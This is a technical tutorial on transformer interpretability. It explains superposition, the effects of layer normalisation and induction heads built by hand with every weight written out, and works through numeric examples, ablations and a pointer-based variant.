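One-hot blocks are too large for a real vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so four one-hot blocks (for example, for the current token, the two before it and the predicted next token) need 201,028 dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 has a residual stream of 768 dimensions. With 201,028 dimensions, a single multiplied-out QK matrix would have about 40 billion entries.

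Even much smaller blocks would soon use up the 768 dimensions. Twelve heads that each write to their own 64 dimensions fill the stream in one layer and leave no room for the embeddings. MLPs make the shortage worse, since each usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

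A model can fit more items into the stream if they don't have to be exactly separate. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses random vectors whose entries are normally distributed with variance $1/d$. Each vector has a length of about 1, and the dot product of two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.036 for $d = 768$. The vectors are nearly orthogonal, and there can be far more than 768 of them. Storing items in overlapping directions like this is called superposition.

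The overlaps add up when several items share one vector. Suppose the stream holds the sum of ten random token vectors, and a later layer tests for a token by taking the dot product with that token's vector. If the token is present, the result is 1 plus nine random overlaps. These partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number, and the noise is about $\sqrt{9/768} \approx 0.11$. If the token is absent, the result is about 0, with nearly the same noise.

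This looks safe, but a test over the whole vocabulary gives the noise about 50,000 chances to produce a large value. Standard estimates for the extremes of normally distributed numbers give these typical results:

| Items stored | Typical noise | Lowest result for a stored token | Highest result for an absent token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
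| 20 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

768 dimensions can hold ten tokens at once with a comfortable margin, but at around twenty the model starts to make errors in distinguishing stored tokens from absent ones. Distinguishing tokens is easier in attention, because a head compares only the positions in the text, not the whole vocabulary.

### Storing associations and marking roles

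Random vectors also need matrices that can act on them. Bietti and colleagues build these from outer products. The outer product $v u^T$ of two vectors is a matrix that turns $u$ into $v$ if $u$ has length 1. To store many associations, they add up the outer products:

$$W = \sum_k v_k u_k^T, \qquad W u_i = v_i\,(u_i^T u_i) + \sum_{k \neq i} v_k\,(u_k^T u_i) \approx v_i + \text{noise}$$

With one-hot vectors, the noise is zero and each outer product is a matrix with a single 1. The identity matrix in a token block is the sum of the outer products that associate each token with itself.

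Multiplying a token's vector by a random matrix $M$ marks its role. The result $M u_A$ has about the same length as $u_A$ and is nearly orthogonal to it, so it can represent "A as the previous token". B after A is then $u_B + M u_A$, and A after B is $u_A + M u_B$. The two sums are clearly different, even though all four vectors share the same $d$ dimensions. In a block layout, the matrix that moves a token from the current-token block to the previous-token block marks the role without noise.

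In their two-layer model, $M$ is simply the OV matrix of the first head, left at its random starting values. The second head needs to match a current token A with positions that hold $M u_A$, so its QK matrix is

$$W_{QK}^{(2)} = \sum_k u_k\, (M u_k)^T$$

At the second A, this gives a score of about 1 for the position after the first A and about 0 for most others. The position vectors and current tokens are also in the stream, but they are nearly orthogonal to every $M u_k$ and add only noise. The first head works the same way with position vectors $p_t$, using the QK matrix $\sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^T$ to associate each position with the one before.

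Bietti and colleagues tested this on sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65, in which some characters always had the same successor within a sequence. Their residual stream had 128 dimensions, whereas one-hot blocks for the current, previous and predicted characters and for the position would have needed 3 × 65 + 256 = 451. When they trained only the two QK matrices and the final output matrix, gradient descent recovered the intended associations and the model reached near-perfect accuracy, but gradient descent could learn the QK matrices only after it had learned the output matrix.

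They assume that $d$ is large enough to keep the noise harmless and leave the exact errors to later work. When a matrix stores $N$ random pairs, the other pairs add noise roughly estimated at $\sqrt{N}/d$ to each test. This is about 0.06 for 65 pairs in 128 dimensions but 0.29 for 50,257 pairs in 768. In the second case, the highest-scoring of the roughly 50,000 wrong tokens would usually score above the right one.

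Copying can avoid this problem because the rule is the same for every token. The designer can use $W_{QK}^{(2)} = M^T$ instead of the sum. The score for tokens $q$ and $k$ is then $(M u_q)^T (M u_k)$, which is about 1 if the tokens are the same and otherwise noise of size about $1/\sqrt{d}$, regardless of vocabulary size.

Because $W$ is linear, it must map $u_i + u_j$ to $W u_i + W u_j$, so it also can't store a separate answer for "both $i$ and $j$ are present". Bietti and colleagues note that storing one requires a nonlinear memory, such as an MLP.

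### Keeping layer normalisation from distorting the blocks

Layer normalisation depends on everything in the vector, so a large number in one block changes how later layers see all the others. Suppose that a stream of eight dimensions starts with two 1s, one for the token and one for the position, as Vogel's does. Compare it with a vector that has 1024 in one dimension and 1 in another:

| Vector | Mean | Spread | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | 1024 becomes |
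| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.577 | 1.732 | – |
| (1024, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 128.1 | 338.6 | −0.3784 | −0.3754 | 2.646 |

Normalisation leaves a difference of 2.31 between a 1 and a 0 in the first vector but only 0.003 in the second, which is about 780 times smaller. To detect the 1, a later head would need a much larger β at positions with the 1024 than at positions without it.

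The large factor also stops being useful for the output. If a layer normalisation came before the unembedding, as it does in GPT-2, the gap between the two logits in Vogel's model after "aa" would shrink from 1023 to about 3, and the probability of b would drop from practically 100% to about 95%. A factor larger than 1024 wouldn't help, because normalisation would divide it out. The designer would have to put the factor after the normalisation, in its learned scale or in the unembedding.

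Vogel removed the layer normalisation after seeing it turn 1s and 0s into about 1.732 and −0.577. According to a footnote on vgel.me, its learned scale and shift could have reversed the effect, but Vogel would have had to recalculate them after every unrelated change to the model. The reversal also works only if every position has the same mean and spread, since the same scale and shift apply at every position.

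A designer can guarantee this by encoding the values suitably. Yang and colleagues represent "false" as the pair (+1, −1) and "true" as (−1, +1). A stream made of such pairs has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the truth values are, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. This encoding takes twice as many dimensions. An empty slot can't be (0, 0), because that would lower the variance, so it has to start as "false". A head that sets it to "true" must then add (−2, +2).

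Ordinary one-hot blocks can work too, if each block contains exactly one 1 at every position by the time a layer reads it. All positions then have the same mean and spread, so one fixed correction works for the whole text. The first position has no previous token, but a special start token can fill the block there. Attention also has to be sharp, because a head that splits its attention equally between two different tokens writes two values of 0.5, which keeps the mean the same but reduces the spread.

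## An induction head with every weight written out

Two attention heads in successive layers are enough for the copying task, and with a small vocabulary every weight fits on a page. The model here has a vocabulary of five tokens, S, A, B, C and D, and reads up to six tokens at a time. Every text begins with the start token S. The example prompt is S C A B D A, and the correct next token is B, because B followed the earlier A.

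The residual stream has 21 dimensions in four blocks:

| Block | Dimensions | Written by | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current token | 1–5 | $W_E$ | one-hot token, in the order S, A, B, C, D |
| Position | 6–11 | $W_P$ | one-hot position |
| Previous token | 12–16 | head in layer 1 | empty at the start |
| Output | 17–21 | head in layer 2 | empty at the start |

Each layer has one head. There are no MLPs, biases or layer normalisation, but the causal mask stays.

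### The matrices

In the matrices below, each row and column represents a block, in the order of the table. The previous-token head in layer 1 has

$$W_{QK}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&L&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad L = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0&0 \\ 1&0&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&1&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&1&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&1&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ I&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

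Each row of $L$ corresponds to a receiving position and each column to a position it might read, so each position matches the one before it. The OV matrix copies the current token from that earlier position into the receiving position's previous-token block.

The induction head in layer 2 has

$$W_{QK}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&I&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ I&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

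Its QK matrix compares the current token at the receiving position with the previous token at each position it might read. Its OV matrix copies the current token from the chosen position into the output block. The unembedding reads only that block and multiplies it by a gain of 10:

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 10\,I \end{pmatrix}$$

The four QK and OV matrices have 1,764 entries, of which 20 are 1 and the rest 0.

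The third Transformer Circuits Thread exercise asks for a pair of heads like this in terms of separate query, key, value and output matrices. One possible answer for this model is:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $W_Q$ | $(0 \;\; L^T \;\; 0 \;\; 0)$ | $(I \;\; 0 \;\; 0 \;\; 0)$ |
| $W_K$ | $(0 \;\; I \;\; 0 \;\; 0)$ | $(0 \;\; 0 \;\; I \;\; 0)$ |
| $W_V$ | $(I \;\; 0 \;\; 0 \;\; 0)$ | $(I \;\; 0 \;\; 0 \;\; 0)$ |
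| $W_O$ | $(0 \;\; 0 \;\; I \;\; 0)^T$ | $(0 \;\; 0 \;\; 0 \;\; I)^T$ |

In layer 1, the query at position 4 and the key at position 3 are then both the one-hot vector for position 3.

Bietti and colleagues build this circuit from random vectors instead of one-hot vectors. In their version, a third sum of outer products maps each attended token to its output vector.

### Running the prompt

Suppose first that the previous-token head is exact, with all its attention one position back. The induction head uses β = 5. The streams then contain the following:

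| Position | Current token | Previous token after layer 1 | Output block after layer 2 (S, A, B, C, D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | S | S | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | C | S | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| 3 | A | C | (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333, 0) |
| 4 | B | A | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0) |
| 5 | D | B | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
| 6 | A | D | (0.007, 0.013, 0.967, 0.007, 0.007) |

After layer 1, the stream at position 4 is (0,0,1,0,0 | 0,0,0,1,0,0 | 0,1,0,0,0 | 0,0,0,0,0). Its first three blocks encode the token B, position 4 and the previous token A.

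At position 6, the induction head searches for "previous token A". Only position 4 matches, so its score is 5 and the other five scores are 0. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$, position 4 gets

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 5} = \frac{148.4}{153.4} \approx 0.967$$

of the attention, and each of the others gets 0.0065. A collects two of these small shares, from positions 3 and 6, which is why its entry is 0.013. After the gain of 10, the logits are 9.67 for B, 0.13 for A and 0.07 for the other three tokens, and softmax gives B a probability of 0.9997.

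If the previous-token head also uses β = 5, its attention is a little soft too. At position 4 it puts 0.980 on the A at position 3 and 0.0066 on each of the other three positions. The induction head's score for position 4 drops from 5 to 4.90, and scores of up to 0.07 appear at three other positions, where the record now contains a trace of A. The induction head puts 0.963 of its attention on position 4, and the probability of B still rounds to 0.9997.

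The gain matters more than this softness. With a gain of 1, the head would still put 96.7% of its attention on the right position, but the probability of B would be only 39%, because logits of about 1 and 0 are close together for a softmax over five tokens. The gain needed also depends on the vocabulary size $V$, since with perfect attention and a gain of $g$, the probability of B is $e^g/(e^g + V - 1)$. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a gain of 10 would give B a probability of only 30%, and reaching 99% would require a gain of about 15.4.

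The separate output block prevents the conflict that Vogel used a large output factor to overcome. If the induction head wrote to the current-token block and the unembedding read that block, the A already there would add 10 to A's logit, giving A a probability of 61% and B 39%.

### How the two heads compose

The stream after layer 1 is the sum of the starting vectors and the output of the previous-token head. Both the query and the key of the induction head could use either part, so its score for a pair of positions expands into four terms:

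- Both from the starting vectors: zero, because the key comes from the previous-token block, which is empty at the start.
- The query from the first head's output and the key from the starting vectors (Q-composition): zero, because $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ takes the query from the current-token block, and the first head doesn't write there.
- Both from the first head's output: zero for the same reason.
- The query from the starting vectors and the key from the first head's output (K-composition): the only term left.

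For receiving position $i$ and candidate position $j$, this term is

$$\beta \sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk}\; x_i^T\, W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} I&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first head's attention $A^{(1)}_{jk}$ is 1 when $k = j-1$ and 0 otherwise. The identity block compares the token at $i$ with the token at $k$, so the score is β if the token at $i$ matches the token just before $j$, and 0 otherwise. For $i = 6$ and $j = 4$, the block compares the A's at positions 6 and 3, even though the induction head attends to position 4.

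Elhage and colleagues write this term as $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$ and describe it as the minimal way to create an induction head. The three factors describe what happens to the query, what happens to the key, and how the head compares them. $\mathrm{Id}$ means that the query's information stays at its own position. $A^{h_{-1}}$ means that the key's information has moved one position forward, from the token before. $W$ is the comparison between tokens, in this model

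$$W = W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_E = I.$$

Elhage and colleagues require $W$ to match equal tokens and the OV path to copy. The OV path here is $W_U W_{OV}^{(2)} W_E = 10\,I$, so each token raises only its own logit.

By their composition measure, the two heads have a K-composition of $\sqrt5/(\sqrt5\sqrt5) \approx 0.45$, about twice the chance level of 0.22 for 21 dimensions. Q- and V-composition are exactly 0. The previous-token block only holds the record temporarily, since the product of the two matrices maps current token to current token. In a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports the same arrangement in trained two-layer models. The first head copies information to a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix maps it back to the usual token embedding.

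### How β must grow with the length of the text

Suppose one position among $n$ matches, and the head should give it a share $s$ of the attention. Solving $s = e^\beta/(e^\beta + n - 1)$ for β gives

$$\beta = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For a share of 99%, the second term is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. Every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to β:

| Positions | β needed for 99% | Share of the match at β = 5 |
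| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6.2 | 96.7% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 0.15% |

The table assumes an exact previous-token head. If that head uses the same β, its errors range from harmless to severe as β gets smaller. Consider a match near the end of 1,000 tokens. With β = 11.5, the previous-token head puts 99% of its attention one position back, which lowers the induction head's attention to the match from 99% to about 98.9%. With β = 5, the previous-token head puts only 13% of its attention there. This reduces the induction head's score for the match from 5 to 0.65, and the match gets about 0.2% of the attention, hardly more than any other position. A match near the beginning would get more attention, because the previous-token head has fewer positions to choose from there.

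The logarithm appears because all the wrong positions score below the right one by the same amount. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, give a rule for other patterns of scores. Let $N(t)$ be the number of positions whose raw score, before multiplication by β, is within $t$ of the highest, counting the highest itself. The critical size of β is the largest value of $\ln N(t)/t$ over all positive $t$. If β grows much more slowly than this, the difference in weight between the top two positions vanishes, and if it grows much faster, one position gets nearly all the attention. In the copying model, $N(t)$ jumps from 1 to $n$ at $t = 1$, so the critical size is $\ln n$.

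Near misses raise the required β. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 positions have a raw score of 0.5 instead of 0 because they match half of the head's query. Then $N(0.5) = 101$, and $\ln 101/0.5 \approx 9.2$ is larger than $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Giving the full match 99% of the attention then requires β ≈ 18.4 instead of 11.5.

Hayase and Karakida's measurements on trained models don't fit a plain logarithm either. When they tested the language model Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than any it was trained on, it predicted best with β growing roughly as $(\ln n)^2$ or slightly faster. In a 124-million-parameter GPT model that learned a separate β for each length, β grew only about as fast as $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

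Bietti and colleagues note that enlarging the key matrices has the same effect as raising β. But for any fixed β and key matrices, the head stops working once the sequence is long enough. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove this for softmax attention in general in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than δ, no position among n can get more than $e^\delta/n$ of the attention. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the difference between scores does have such a limit.

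They also measured δ in Google's Gemma language models on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average over all heads was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter model. If a single position led all the others by 5.69, it would get about 7% of the attention. To get 99% at this length, it would need a lead of 12.9. The widest spread in the smaller model was 14.78, so at least one of its heads could give a single position that much attention. These figures cover heads of every kind, including many whose functions may not require picking out a single token.

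### First position, doubled letters and several matches

The first position has no predecessor. Because of the mask, the previous-token head can attend only to position 1 itself, so it records "previous token S" there. The record is false, but it does no harm later in the text because S occurs only once and no later position searches for it. (At position 1 itself, the model predicts another S.)

Without a start token, the same error would make some predictions wrong. In the text A B D A, the first position would hold an A with the false record "previous token A". The last A would match both this position and B's, and the head would split its attention between them. The last position also adds a small share to A, so the model would predict A with 50.3% and B with 48.7%. A start token fixes this, and so does a large negative score on positions that lack a true predecessor. *Induction Heads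 Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method in a hand-built circuit that can match several tokens at once.

Doubled letters need no special treatment. In S C A A, the second A has the record "previous token A", so it matches itself and the head copies A. This is correct because the first A was followed by an A. A mask that stopped positions from attending to themselves would lose this match. If the text continues to S C A A D A, the last A matches both the second A and D, which each get 49.3% of the attention. The final probabilities are 51% for A and 48% for D. A is higher because two of the positions that don't match also hold an A.

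With $m$ matches, each gets a share of the attention equal to $e^\beta/(m e^\beta + n - m)$. The output block therefore contains the successors roughly in proportion to how often each followed the current token. In the text S A B A C A B A, for example, the current token A was followed by B twice and by C once. With the position block widened to eight dimensions and β = 5, the output block holds 0.659 for B and 0.330 for C.

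The final probabilities are much more lopsided. The gain of 10 makes the logits 6.59 and 3.30, and softmax turns a ratio of two to one into 96% for B and 3.6% for C. A gain of 2.1 would restore the ratio, but then B would have a probability of only 65% in the original prompt, where it should be nearly certain. No single gain works for both, since a softmax needs the logarithms of the frequencies and this readout is linear. D'Angelo and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the output block itself as the probabilities, with no final softmax. (They prove what this version estimates, including how a finite β mixes in the successors of partial matches.)

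A larger circuit can also use more context to choose between successors. In S C A B D A D C A, the first A was followed by B and the second by D, so the one-token circuit splits its attention between them. The last two tokens are C A, and only B came after that pair earlier. D'Angelo and colleagues add a second head in layer 1 that records the token two positions back in a separate block. The induction head then also compares the token before the current one with that block. With β = 5 for each comparison, B scores 10 and D scores 5, so B gets 99.3% of the attention.

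Elhage and colleagues describe the extra term as $A^{h_{-1}} \otimes A^{h_{-2}} \otimes W$, where the query's information comes from one position back and the key's from two. However, D is now a half match, so a longer text needs a larger β to suppress positions like it.

### When nothing matches

Swapping the last two tokens of the original prompt gives S C A B A D. D hasn't occurred before, so all six scores are 0 and each position gets one sixth of the attention. The output block then contains the average of the six tokens. A occurs twice and the other tokens once, so the logits are 3.33 for A and 1.67 for the rest. The model therefore predicts A with a probability of 57% because A is the most frequent token, not because of the induction rule.

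MadHatter's grammar head had the same trouble at an adjective without a noun, and the same remedy works here: a weak match with a position from which the head copies nothing. A resting score on S provides this if it is lower than the score of a match but higher than 0. Two changes to layer 2 are enough:

$$W_{QK}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} R&0&I&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5&0&0&0&0 \\ 0.5&0&0&0&0 \\ 0.5&0&0&0&0 \\ 0.5&0&0&0&0 \\ 0.5&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

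and, in $W_{OV}^{(2)}$, a 0 in place of the 1 that copied S. Whatever the current token is, the first change adds 0.5 to the raw score of the position holding S. With β = 10, S scores 5 and a match scores 10. The second change makes the head copy nothing from S. With exact layer-1 records, the results are:

| Prompt | Attention on the match | Attention on S | Attention elsewhere | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
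| S C A B D A | 99.31% | 0.67% | 0.02% | B, 99.98% |
| S C A B A D | no match | 96.74% | 3.26% | A 21%; B, C, D 20% each; S 19% |

In the second case, the head adds almost nothing to the stream, and the model assigns nearly equal probability to all five tokens. Both changes are necessary. If the head still copied S, it would predict S with 99.97% probability whenever nothing matched. The second change also removes the spurious prediction of S at position 1.

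Fruit of Preterition, a blog that sets the induction head as an exercise, assumes in its solution to an easier task that leftover attention goes to the start token and "does nothing". For that to hold, the resting score has to grow with the length of the text. With 1,000 positions, a resting score of 5 holds only 13% of the attention when nothing matches. For S to hold 99% in that case, and for a match to take 99% when there is one, the resting score has to be 11.5 and β about 16.1. That β is 4.6 higher than it would be without a resting position, because a match has to get about 99 times as much attention as S, just as S gets 99 times as much as all other positions combined when nothing matches.

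Softmax creates this need because attention weights always sum to 1. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a related task in which a model must act at a trigger token and do nothing elsewhere. It proves that any one-layer softmax attention model with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position without a trigger. It also gives a model that solves the task without doing this, using ReLU instead of softmax so that the attention weights can all be zero. Elhage and colleagues saw trained induction heads attend to the first token in the same situation.

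In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, the start token's vector holds $1/V$ for each of the $V$ tokens, so attention on it adds an equal amount to every token's probability, as if each token had already appeared as a successor the same number of times. This is useful when the successors of a token are random and one observation shouldn't settle the prediction. To imitate one extra observation of each of five tokens, the resting score has to be $\beta + \ln 5$, which is above the score of a match. After one observation of B, the probability of B is then $(1+1)/(1+5)$, or one third. If the head should copy after a single example, the resting score has to be below the score of a match.

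### Breaking one matrix at a time

Each matrix in the circuit has a characteristic failure. The following results are for the original prompt, with β = 5, no resting score and an exact previous-token head except where the change affects it:

| Change | What happens | Top prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $W_{QK}^{(1)} = 0$ | each position records an average of all tokens so far | A, 95% |
| $W_{QK}^{(1)}$ transposed | each position searches for the next one, which the mask hides, so the result is the same | A, 95% |
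| $W_{OV}^{(1)} = 0$ | the previous-token block stays empty | A, 57% |
| $W_{QK}^{(2)} = 0$ | the induction head ignores the previous-token block | A, 57% |
| $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ compares current token with current token | the head attends to the two A's | A, 99.98% |
| $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ transposed | the head searches for D, the token before the last A | D, 99.97% |
| $W_{OV}^{(2)} = 0$ | the output block stays empty | all five, 20% each |
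| $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ copies the previous-token block | the head attends to B but copies the A recorded there | A, 99.97% |
| Gain of 1 in $W_U$ | attention is right but the logits are too close | B, 39% |

Two of the failures produce the same predictions and the same attention in the induction head. If $W_{OV}^{(1)} = 0$ or $W_{QK}^{(2)} = 0$, the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ is zero, so every score is zero and the attention is uniform. The two failures can be told apart only in the stream after layer 1, where the previous-token block is empty if $W_{OV}^{(1)} = 0$ but holds the correct record if $W_{QK}^{(2)} = 0$.

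The failure with $W_{QK}^{(1)} = 0$ is less obvious. The previous-token head then averages over all tokens up to each position, so the records at positions 3 and 6 are each one third A, while the record at position 4, where B is, is only one quarter A. The induction head therefore attends most to the two positions that hold A and repeats the current token. Both matrices in layer 2 are correct, although the confident prediction of A alone could look like a copying error there.

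## Other ways to build the same copying behaviour

The pair of heads built above passes the behavioural test that Olsson and colleagues use to identify induction heads, but circuits with no previous-token head also pass it. One such circuit copies the position of the earlier token instead of its identity, and another shifts the keys inside a single layer.

### One step back with sines and cosines

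With one-hot positions, the QK matrix of the previous-token head needs a separate entry for every position. Sine and cosine positions need only one small matrix for all of them. Each position $t$ becomes a point on a circle:

$$p_t = \begin{pmatrix} \cos \omega t \\ \sin \omega t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{\text{period}}$$

The period is the number of tokens in a full turn. Moving forward one position turns the point by the angle ω, wherever it starts, so the same rotation matrix works everywhere:

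$$R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega & -\sin\omega \\ \sin\omega & \cos\omega \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\,p_t = p_{t+1}$$

To look one step back, a head turns its query the other way, with $R^T$. The score for position $j$ is then

$$(R^T p_i)^T p_j = p_{i-1}^T\, p_j = \cos\big(\omega\,(i-1-j)\big),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at $j = i-1$. In the position block, $W_{QK}$ is simply $R$.

The peak is in the right place but can be very broad. With a period of 16, each step is 22.5 degrees, so the positions on either side of the target each score cos 22.5° = 0.924. At position 8 with β = 5, the head puts only 38% of its attention on position 7 and 26% each on positions 6 and 8. It would need a β of about 70 to put 99% on position 7.

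A period of 4 makes each step 90 degrees, so the neighbours score 0. But the scores then repeat every four tokens, and the head can't tell one position back from five back. Using both periods together solves the problem, because the scores add up:

| Distance from the target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period 16 | 1 | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.383 | 0 | −1 |
| Period 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
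| Sum | 2 | 0.924 | −0.293 | 0.383 | 1 | 0 |

At position 8 with β = 5, the target now gets 98% of the attention. Doubling β with the slow wave alone gives only 50%, so the doubling of the highest score doesn't fully explain the increase.

This head solves one of the Transformer Circuits Thread exercises, which is to build a previous-token head with four-dimensional queries and keys. Four dimensions are enough for two cosine-sine pairs, but real models have many more. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) gives the standard formula, in which the pairs' periods range from about 6 tokens to about 63,000.

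### Copying a position instead of a token

The same exercises use this rotation in a "pointer arithmetic" version of the induction head. Its first head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies that occurrence's position. The second head moves this position forward by one and attends there.

For the vocabulary S, A, B, C and D, the stream needs 18 dimensions:

| Block | Dimensions | Content |
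| --- | --- | --- |
| Current token | 1–5 | one-hot token |
| Position | 6–9 | cosine and sine for periods 16 and 4 |
| Pointer | 10–13 | empty at the start; written by head 1 |
| Output | 14–18 | empty at the start; written by head 2 |

With the blocks in this order, head 1 has

$$W_{QK}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} I&0&0&0 \\ 0&-\tfrac12 I&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&I&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

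The upper identity block in $W_{QK}^{(1)}$ matches equal tokens, so on its own it would also match the current token with itself. The block $-\tfrac12 I$ cancels this match by subtracting half the dot product of the two positions, which lowers the score at the token's own position by 1.

Head 2 has

$$W_{QK}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&R^T&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.924&-0.383&0&0 \\ 0.383&0.924&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&-1 \\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0 \\ I&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

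Here $R$ contains one rotation for each period. The unembedding again reads the output block with a gain of 10.

At the last token of S C A B D A, with β = 10 in both heads, the scores before multiplication by β and the resulting attention are:

| Position | Token | Head 1 score | Head 1 attention | Head 2 score | Head 2 attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | S | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.38 | under 0.01% |
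| 2 | C | −0.50 | under 0.01% | −0.29 | under 0.01% |
| 3 | A | 0.81 | 99.6% | 0.92 | under 0.01% |
| 4 | B | 0.15 | 0.1% | 1.99 | over 99.99% |
| 5 | D | −0.46 | under 0.01% | 0.92 | under 0.01% |
| 6 | A | 0.00 | 0.03% | −0.29 | under 0.01% |

Head 1 writes almost exactly $p_3$ into the pointer block at position 6. Head 2 turns it into $p_4$, attends to position 4 and copies B, which gets a probability of 0.9998. Head 2's attention and the prediction are nearly the same as in the circuit with a previous-token head.

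The two heads are linked by Q-composition, because the output of head 1 enters the queries of head 2. The score that head 2 gives position $j$ is

$$\beta \sum_k A^{(1)}_{ik}\; x_k^T \left(W_{OV}^{(1)}\right)^T W_{QK}^{(2)}\, x_j \;=\; \beta \sum_k A^{(1)}_{ik}\; p_{k+1}^T\, p_j$$

The sum runs over the positions that head 1 attends to from the receiving position $i$, whereas in K-composition it runs over those that head 1 attends to from the candidate $j$. On Elhage and colleagues' measure, this pair scores 0.5 for Q-composition and 0 for K-composition, while the previous-token pair scored 0 and 0.45.

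The pointer circuit is less reliable when the text has no match or more than one. In S C A B A D, the token D has no earlier copy. Head 1 attends mostly to S and B, because the term that penalises its own position happens to raise the scores at those distances. The blurred pointer sends 88% of head 2's attention to C, and the model predicts C with a probability of 99.9%. To fix this, both heads would need a resting position, because if only head 1 had one, its empty pointer would give every position the same score in head 2.

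In S A B A C A, the first two A's have different successors. The penalty happens to favour the nearer A, so the model predicts C. If head 1 split its attention equally between the two A's, the pointer would be the average of the vectors for positions 2 and 4, and head 2 would match against the average of those for positions 3 and 5. That average scores 0.854 with positions 3 and 5 but 0.924 with position 4, so head 2 would copy the A at position 4 instead of either correct answer, B or C. One-hot positions avoid this because an average of two one-hot vectors has no overlap with a third.

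Olsson and colleagues report evidence of the pointer mechanism in GPT-2. Their own models couldn't have learned it, because those models don't add position to the residual stream. They found mainly K-composition in those models, so this result is only weak evidence of which mechanism a model would learn if both were available.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) connects the pointer design to a model of how people recall lists of words. In that model, a word brings back the context in which the person first met it, which cues the next word. The context plays the part of the position, so the model can be rewritten as a Q-composition head. The paper also reports that one of GPT-2 small's induction heads, like human recall, favours tokens near the earlier match, especially those after it. This similarity in behaviour doesn't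 establish that the head uses the same mechanism, because a previous-token head with slightly soft attention would also leave traces of A at neighbouring positions, and an induction head that read them would show a similar bias.

### When position never reaches the values

The pointer design needs head 1 to copy a position, so its values must contain one. Models that add position vectors to the token embeddings meet this condition. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that most current relative schemes don't, because they bring position in only when the model computes attention scores. (Nothing in the word "relative" requires this. It only means that a scheme represents distances between tokens instead of their places in the text.)

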